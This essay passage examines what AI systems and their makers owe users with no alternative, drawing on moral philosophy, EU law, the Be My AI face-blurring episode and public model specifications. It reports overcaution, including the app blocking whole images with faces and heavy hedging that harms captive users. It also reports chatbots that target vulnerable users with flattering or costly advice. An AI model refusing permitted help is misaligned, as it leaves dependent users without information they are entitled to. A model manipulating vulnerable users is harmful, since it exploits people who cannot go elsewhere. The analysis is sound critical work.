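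Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may produce results sooner. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, without anyone having to prove that a particular person belonged to a protected group. On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of services subject to these stricter safety rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

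Proving targeted manipulation would be difficult under either law. The victims may be pleased with the chatbot and never complain, and it will respond normally to an investigator's ordinary questions. Williams and colleagues point out that the best check uses conversations like those in the model's training, which normally only the developer has. The Commission can now demand documents and access to general-purpose models. Its staff could send a model the same request hundreds of times while changing only the user's profile, for example by adding that the person is blind, or lives alone and has nobody else to ask. If the advice became more flattering or more expensive for those users, the difference would be evidence of targeting, which an average score cannot provide.

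## What honesty and openness AI systems owe users who cannot go elsewhere

The EU ban on exploiting vulnerable people does not cover honest mistakes or a company's decision to switch off a feature its blind users depend on. Whether companies owe captive users more than the law requires is a moral question, and philosophers and lawyers argued about versions of it long before chatbots. The duties fall on people and organisations, so saying that a model owes its users honesty is shorthand for saying that its developers ought to train it to be honest.

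### Why dependence creates duties

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as accepting that another person could harm you while not expecting them to. Someone who trusts hands over something they care about, along with some freedom to decide how to look after it. Baier complained that moral philosophers had focused on agreements between free and roughly equal adults and neglected children and others who trust from a weak position.

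She also proposed a test: a trusting relationship is decent only if it would survive each side learning what the other is relying on. A companion app fails if it hints that it has one more thing to say whenever someone logs off, because the company relies on users not understanding why it does this. A label-reading app passes if its maker would be comfortable with users knowing exactly how often it is wrong.

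The caller stuck with Social Security's phone bot doesn't trust it, so Baier's account gives little guidance on what the agency owes him. Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) fits his case better. Goodin argued that if your interests depend heavily on what I do, I have a special responsibility to protect them, whether or not I promised to. He thought dependence becomes exploitable when power is unequal, the weaker party needs something, only the stronger party can supply it, and the stronger party can grant or refuse it at will. Removing any one of these conditions is enough to prevent exploitation. A legal right to speak to an official, for example, would limit the agency's discretion even though the caller would still need the money.

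One objection is that Goodin's principle penalises whoever tries to help. A company that builds an app for blind people acquires duties to them, while a company that ignores them seems to acquire none. According to this objection, if it is acceptable to offer nothing, it should also be acceptable to offer something flawed that leaves people better off.

The duty arises partly because people reorganise their lives around a service. A hospital cancels its interpreters, or a blind man stops asking his neighbour to read the post, and if the service is later withdrawn, they are worse off than if it had never existed. This argument doesn't cover someone who never had an alternative to lose. For that person, the duty depends on Goodin's principle or on a view about fair treatment, and a reader who rejects both will find no basis for it here.

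The law already recognises some duties of this kind. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must take care, keep confidences and put their patients' or clients' interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed lighter duties for online companies, because they know a great deal about their users, who can't realistically monitor them. Under his proposal, a company could still profit from data, but it could not win people's trust and then use what it had learned against them.

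Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company funded by advertising earns more by keeping people hooked, while a doctor is not supposed to make money that way. The company's directors also owe loyalty to shareholders, so the company would serve two groups with opposed interests. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look respectable and delay stronger measures against their market power. Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

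Khan and Pozen's criticism is strong against companion apps that earn more the longer people stay. It is weaker against Be My Eyes, which also provides accessible customer service for corporate customers, according to Deccan Herald. A benefits agency has no shareholders, though it may want to save money. More competition, their preferred remedy, could help users of companion apps, who might move to a rival, but a Social Security claimant would still have only one agency to deal with.

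### What a captive user's consent shows

A user's agreement to an app's terms shows that the app is better for her than going without, but the company may still be treating her quite badly. Companies usually defend their terms by pointing out that users agreed to them. In the earlier invented example, an app that is right 60% of the time is worth 20 points on average to someone who relies on it. If a user's alternative is worth 0, she will put up with adverts, nagging and sold data until they outweigh those 20 points, and then leave. If it is worth −40, she will put up with 60 points' worth before leaving.

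A user's consent means more when she can refuse without losing the whole service. If she can stop the company from keeping her photos and still have her labels read, her agreement to let it keep them is some evidence that she doesn't mind. A company that wants consent to justify a particular term should therefore offer the app without that term. When it can't, it needs another justification, such as showing that the service could not run otherwise.

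### Six norms and who has to keep them

The arguments above support six norms. A model can follow parts of them within a conversation, but each also depends on the company that makes the model or the agency that deploys it.

| Norm | The model's part | The company's or agency's part |
|---|---|---|
| Say which claims are guesses, in a form the user can act on | Name the doubtful word or digit and suggest a next step | Test whether the warnings are accurate and usable |
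| Admit errors and publish failure rates for the group concerned | Give way when a user has good grounds for a challenge | Measure errors by group and contact the people affected |
| Don't name help the user can't reach as if that settled the matter | Ask whether the user can get there | Keep lists of services current, or staff a phone line |
| Don't withhold what a person with alternatives could learn | Answer as fully as the rules allow | Write narrow rules and explain them |
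| Disclose commercial interests | Mention who runs the service when it bears on the advice | Decide what the model is trained to maximise |
| Give notice before a change or withdrawal, and keep a fallback | Pass on changes the company has announced | Almost everything |

Social Security's phone bot shows why it helps to separate what an AI system owes users from what the agency running it owes them. The bot's prepared answers are generally correct, so it is hardly dishonest, but only the agency can give callers an easier way to reach staff.

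### Guesses and errors

A guide-dog user writing for the American Foundation for the Blind reported that GPT-4 nearly always misidentified the dog's harness as a purse or some other leather object. Its descriptions sometimes included a caveat that it couldn't quite see the object, but others were worded confidently. The writer sensibly advises having a back-up for anything delicate, but users who have no back-up can't follow that advice.

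AI systems should tell these users which part of an answer is uncertain. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't do this, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. An AI system that reads medicine labels could say that the drug's name is clear but glare covers the dose, which might be 6 or 8 mg, and ask the user to tilt the box and take another photo.

The suggestion about the photo makes the warning useful to a captive user. In the first section's example, a user whose alternative was worth −40 received a flag from an imperfect check. The flag didn't suggest anything she could do, so she did best to ignore it and act on the answer, which was worth about −5. If a second photo takes effort worth 4 and produces an answer that is right 80% of the time, her expected value rises to 56.

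Warnings like this make answers longer, which is tiring for someone using a screen reader. They also depend on the model being able to estimate, at least roughly, where it is likely to be wrong. If it flags the wrong digit, the user may trust the others more than she should.

An AI system should admit errors during the conversation. If a user asks whether the dog in a picture is really a Rottweiler, the model should look again instead of repeating itself. The company's later admissions are more valuable. If a label-reading app confused two strengths of insulin for a week after an update, the company needs to tell the people who photographed those boxes. Contacting them seems to require a central record of who takes insulin, which many would object to. The app could avoid that by keeping the record on the user's phone and comparing it with a published list of known faults.

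Companies should report failure rates for each group that relies on their AI systems, because an overall average can hide a high rate for Somali speakers or braille readers. Testing each group costs money, and small groups give uncertain results. A company might also drop Somali to avoid publishing a high failure rate for it. A regulator that demands the figures would have to ask what users of a dropped language will get instead.

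### Advice the user cannot follow

Telling a user to see a lawyer or talk to a friend is honest, but if the user has neither, it ends the discussion without resolving anything.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that was meant to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support. The update produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard, and the addendum introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. Guiding people towards others is probably right for most who rely heavily on a chatbot. But if an older woman lives alone and her only daughter is ill and far away, a good answer has to begin by finding out who she could ring tonight. A benchmark that gave full marks for any mention of friends and family would not distinguish that answer from one that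 just told her to contact them.

As with rural patients told to see a doctor, the remedy is for the chatbot to ask what help the person can reach and to support them until they reach it. This requires asking personal questions, and an out-of-date phone number at three in the morning may be worse than none. The approach could also backfire, because a chatbot that helps well in the meantime may make it easier for someone to put off a call they could have made.

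### When Be My AI stopped describing faces

OpenAI's GPT-4 powered Be My AI, the image describer that Be My Eyes began testing with blind users in March 2023. OpenAI reported that by September the test had grown to 16,000 blind and low-vision people, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was an early tester of the tool and had used it to tell shampoo from shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Deccan Herald reports that in mid-2023 the tool stopped describing people's faces to him, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy. He thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

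OpenAI had several reasons. The model could identify well-known people, and it might invent a name for someone who was only slightly famous. Places such as Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information like a faceprint. The company also worried about what the model would say about a person's gender or emotional state.

In September the restriction became much broader. Redmond, writing for the Irish sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, says a colleague couldn't get a description of a photo in her library, and then he and another colleague had the same problem. The app was refusing to describe any part of an image that contained a face. Users found out when it refused their images, and arguments in Facebook groups became heated.

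On 18 September 2023, Be My Eyes published *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, which sided with its users. The company explained that without basic descriptions of faces, blind people find it harder to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. It distinguished describing a face from identifying the person, which it agreed raised harder legal questions, and warned that the app might temporarily "break" while the companies looked for a solution. The descriptions were back the next morning. Redmond asked why, but the chief executive only confirmed that the feature was working and referred Redmond to the earlier statement.

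These users were only partly captive, since they could show most photos to a sighted volunteer or a relative. They had chosen the app, but OpenAI could restrict the model inside it. Bendel (2024) argues more generally that Be My AI's users gain independence but depend on the world view and morality of a provider who can deny them certain descriptions. Complaining may have worked here, although the timing doesn't prove it. Conditions for complaining were certainly better than usual, because everyone could tell that the descriptions had stopped. Users who can't tell that the app has misread a dose have no reason to complain about it on Facebook.

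Mosen's standard, the same access as a sighted person, is a good starting point for deciding what a company may withhold. It supports describing a smile, a beard or a tired expression, since any sighted passer-by could see them. It doesn't support naming strangers, which a passer-by couldn't do. But a sighted person would recognise her cousin in a wedding photo, so the standard also suggests identifying people the user already knows rather than only describing their clothes. OpenAI's caution ruled that out.

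The standard gives the people in the picture less privacy, because a photo goes to a company's computers, whereas a passer-by's glance leaves no copy. Some of what sighted people see in a face is also guesswork that a blind user can't check, so a description of someone's mood should come with the visible evidence, such as raised eyebrows or a clenched jaw. Redmond compares the question with guide dogs in taxis, where society long ago decided that the passenger's need outweighs the driver's objection, and notes that it has not yet decided about faces. Whatever the answer is, blocking the whole image went further than the privacy worries required, since the model could have described the lake and left out the face.

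### Who pays for the advice

Users can judge an answer better when they know who profits from it. If an insurer's chatbot advises against an operation, it should tell the patient that the insurer would have to pay for the operation. An AI companion that recommends the premium plan should make clear that its maker gets the money.

Disclosing a conflict of interest works less well than one might expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

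A warning about an adviser's conflict of interest is most useful to someone who can find another adviser. For captive users, it is better to remove the conflict than to disclose it. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, takes this approach to the company's own sales by prohibiting models from pursuing revenue or upselling as a goal (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user who is short of money wonders about a paid plan, and the model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. Such a rule costs a company sales, and a company with few competitors has the least reason to accept that loss, even though it can most easily afford it.

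### Second Sight and the retinal implant

The Argus II was an artificial retina made by Second Sight, a California company. A camera on the user's glasses sent pictures to a small worn processor, which passed signals to electrodes implanted in the eye. The device let people who had lost their sight to retinal disease make out light, movement and rough shapes. It cost about $150,000.

In *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described what happened to users of Second Sight's implants. More than 350 people around the world had one. In 2019 the company gave up on the product to work on a brain implant, and in 2020 it came close to collapse and laid off most of its staff. A Dutch user whose processor broke that year had to track down replacement equipment himself. An American whose doctors wanted a brain MRI struggled to get the company's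 advice on having one with the implant.

These users had chosen the device with their doctors, but they could not undo the choice without more surgery. If they stopped using it, they would be blind and still have unsupported hardware in one eye. They could tell at once when the picture disappeared, but they could not find out for themselves whether a scanner was safe. When something failed, the only people who understood the system were no longer there to help.

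Patients' consent to the operation can't justify the company ending support, since it covered the risks of the implant but not the risk of the company leaving. But a company without money can't keep supporting everyone, so it has to meet its duty earlier, while it still has money. It could deposit its repair manuals, safety data and software with a hospital or a patients' association, to be released if it stops support. This costs little compared with setting aside money for years of repairs. For a product with a few hundred buyers, requiring such a reserve might mean that nobody launches it, which is a loss to people who have no other treatment. It seems reasonable to require the deposit from every company and the reserve only where, as with an implant, users can't go elsewhere.

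A company should notify an app's users before replacing its model, because what they have learned by testing the old one may no longer hold. Calling the new version "improved" doesn't help much. The notice should describe specific changes, such as worse results on handwriting, so that users know which habits to change. The company could also keep the old version available for a few months, unless it is unsafe or very expensive to run. If a fix is too urgent for advance notice, the company should explain it the day it takes effect.

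### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Two leading developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic describes its constitution, discussed here in the version from January 2026, as both expressing and shaping the character of its model, Claude, and as offering advice on difficult trade-offs, such as between honesty and compassion. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the revision reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

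Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to be open about its mistakes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in OpenAI's Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Under either standard, an AI should not guess confidently at a dose too blurred to read. The companies differ more on how far a business customer can loosen the rule. Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie, whoever asks, though a business can have it decline to discuss a subject. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that explicit instructions can override.

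Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to care that the person has other support too. The endorsement test works well for a student who is letting Claude write her essays. It protects a patient with no doctor much less, because he would endorse relying on almost anything better than nothing. OpenAI's value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For a blind person with a medicine box, that has to mean reading the label well, because encouragement won't enable her to read it herself.

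Anthropic includes the safety of vulnerable groups among the things Claude should weigh. OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Neither company appears to treat having no alternative to AI as a form of vulnerability, although both want their models to attend to a person's circumstances.

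The documents are strongest on engagement. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a caring friend is, one we return to because it does us good. OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Either rule would forbid the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye.

The most important gap in the Spec comes from OpenAI's assumption that people can go elsewhere. OpenAI gave businesses broad latitude in the October 2025 version because it trusted that those with overly restrictive rules would be "less competitive in an open market". In one of its examples, the model should comply when a shop tells it not to bring up other shops. The shopper loses little because she can check other shops herself. If a benefits agency told its model not to bring up appeals, the claimant could not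 turn to a rival agency to learn about them. Other rules in the Spec might well forbid that instruction, but competition would not protect her.

The same version contains commitments for ChatGPT, including easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the new text with the old, reports that these principles are unchanged. OpenAI encourages other businesses to follow them but doesn't require it, partly because people can always use ChatGPT directly. ChatGPT could explain the general rules on overpayments to a caller, but it can't see her file. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in one of the protections that no business can remove, which is that Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can "seek help elsewhere". This protection is valuable to a captive user only if she can get help from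 another source.

Duties to disclose failure rates by language and to give notice before retiring a model belong in contracts, product policies and law, not in either document. OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and that its models don't yet fully match it. But the documents could use examples to address users who cannot go elsewhere. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. One hard case would be a woman alone at midnight with a blurred medicine label, when the pharmacy is closed and a dose is already two hours late.

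### Objections to treating captive users differently

Heavy hedging does the most harm to users with no good alternative, and designers should take this objection most seriously. Suppose an app's answer has a 90% chance of being right, relying on it has an expected value of 80, and a stern warning scares the user out of acting on it. A user who can ask a nearby pharmacist instead, an option worth 60, loses 20, while a user whose alternative is worth −40 loses 120.

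Refusing to answer has the same defect. The first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order may hold for everyone, but the gaps between outcomes differ from user to user. Getting no answer instead of a right one leaves the first user 40 worse off and the second 140 worse off. If the model is only 60% sure, refusing helps the first user and harms the second. The model should usually give its best reading, say what is doubtful and how to check it, and refuse only when a wrong answer would do much more damage than none. This follows from the norm on guesses, and it is a reason to drop most of the disclaimers now in use.

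Some disabled people would object to special treatment of any kind. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise developers for treating disabled people as "passive objects of protection", who supply data and feedback but have little say in the main decisions. In a related warning quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says in its new Spec that a model risks paternalism or worse if it privately decides what someone really wants.

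Most of the six norms give people information or options and leave the decision to them, so the charge doesn't fit these norms well. It fits the blocking of faces, where a company decided what blind adults could know about a photo of their own children. It would also fit rules for blind or elderly users modelled on those for teenagers. The criticism still affects how companies should apply the norms. Blind users, for instance, should help decide how often a label reader interrupts with a warning, because they will have to listen to it. Tang, Lin and colleagues also want human help to be available when AI fails, which is what the fallback provides.

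Another objection, that honesty should be the same for everyone, is largely right. A false statement is no better when made to a person with five doctors than to a person with none, and it would be strange to build a model that behaved best only for desperate users. But the same true statement can leave out more of what one user needs than another. "Ask your pharmacist" may be enough for someone in a city at noon, but it doesn't help someone on an island with no pharmacist. The simplest policy is to give everyone the answer a user with no alternative would need whenever a mistake could be serious, and let people with other options ignore the extra sentence. The stronger duties then fall mainly on companies and agencies, which can treat groups differently in their testing, notice periods and fallbacks without applying different standards of honesty.

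The last and most practical objection is that a company trying to treat captive users well might try to find out who they are, and a list of people with nowhere else to go would be valuable to anyone who wanted to cheat them. A stored note that someone has no alternative would also make it easy for a model trained on approval to target that person, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The new Spec's guidance on using memories and other context could help a model give a remote patient better advice, but it relies on the same sort of data.

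If everyone gets careful answers by default, there is little need for a list of users who have no alternative. When an answer depends on the user's situation, the AI system can ask a specific question, such as whether the user can get to a pharmacy tonight, then use the reply only for that answer and not store it. The company can keep such replies out of advertising and out of training on user approval, and can measure failure rates with paid volunteers instead of labelling its customers. People will still mention that they live alone, as they would to anyone they talk to every day. An outside auditor could check how the company uses such details by applying the same test as for targeted manipulation, comparing prices as well as advice.
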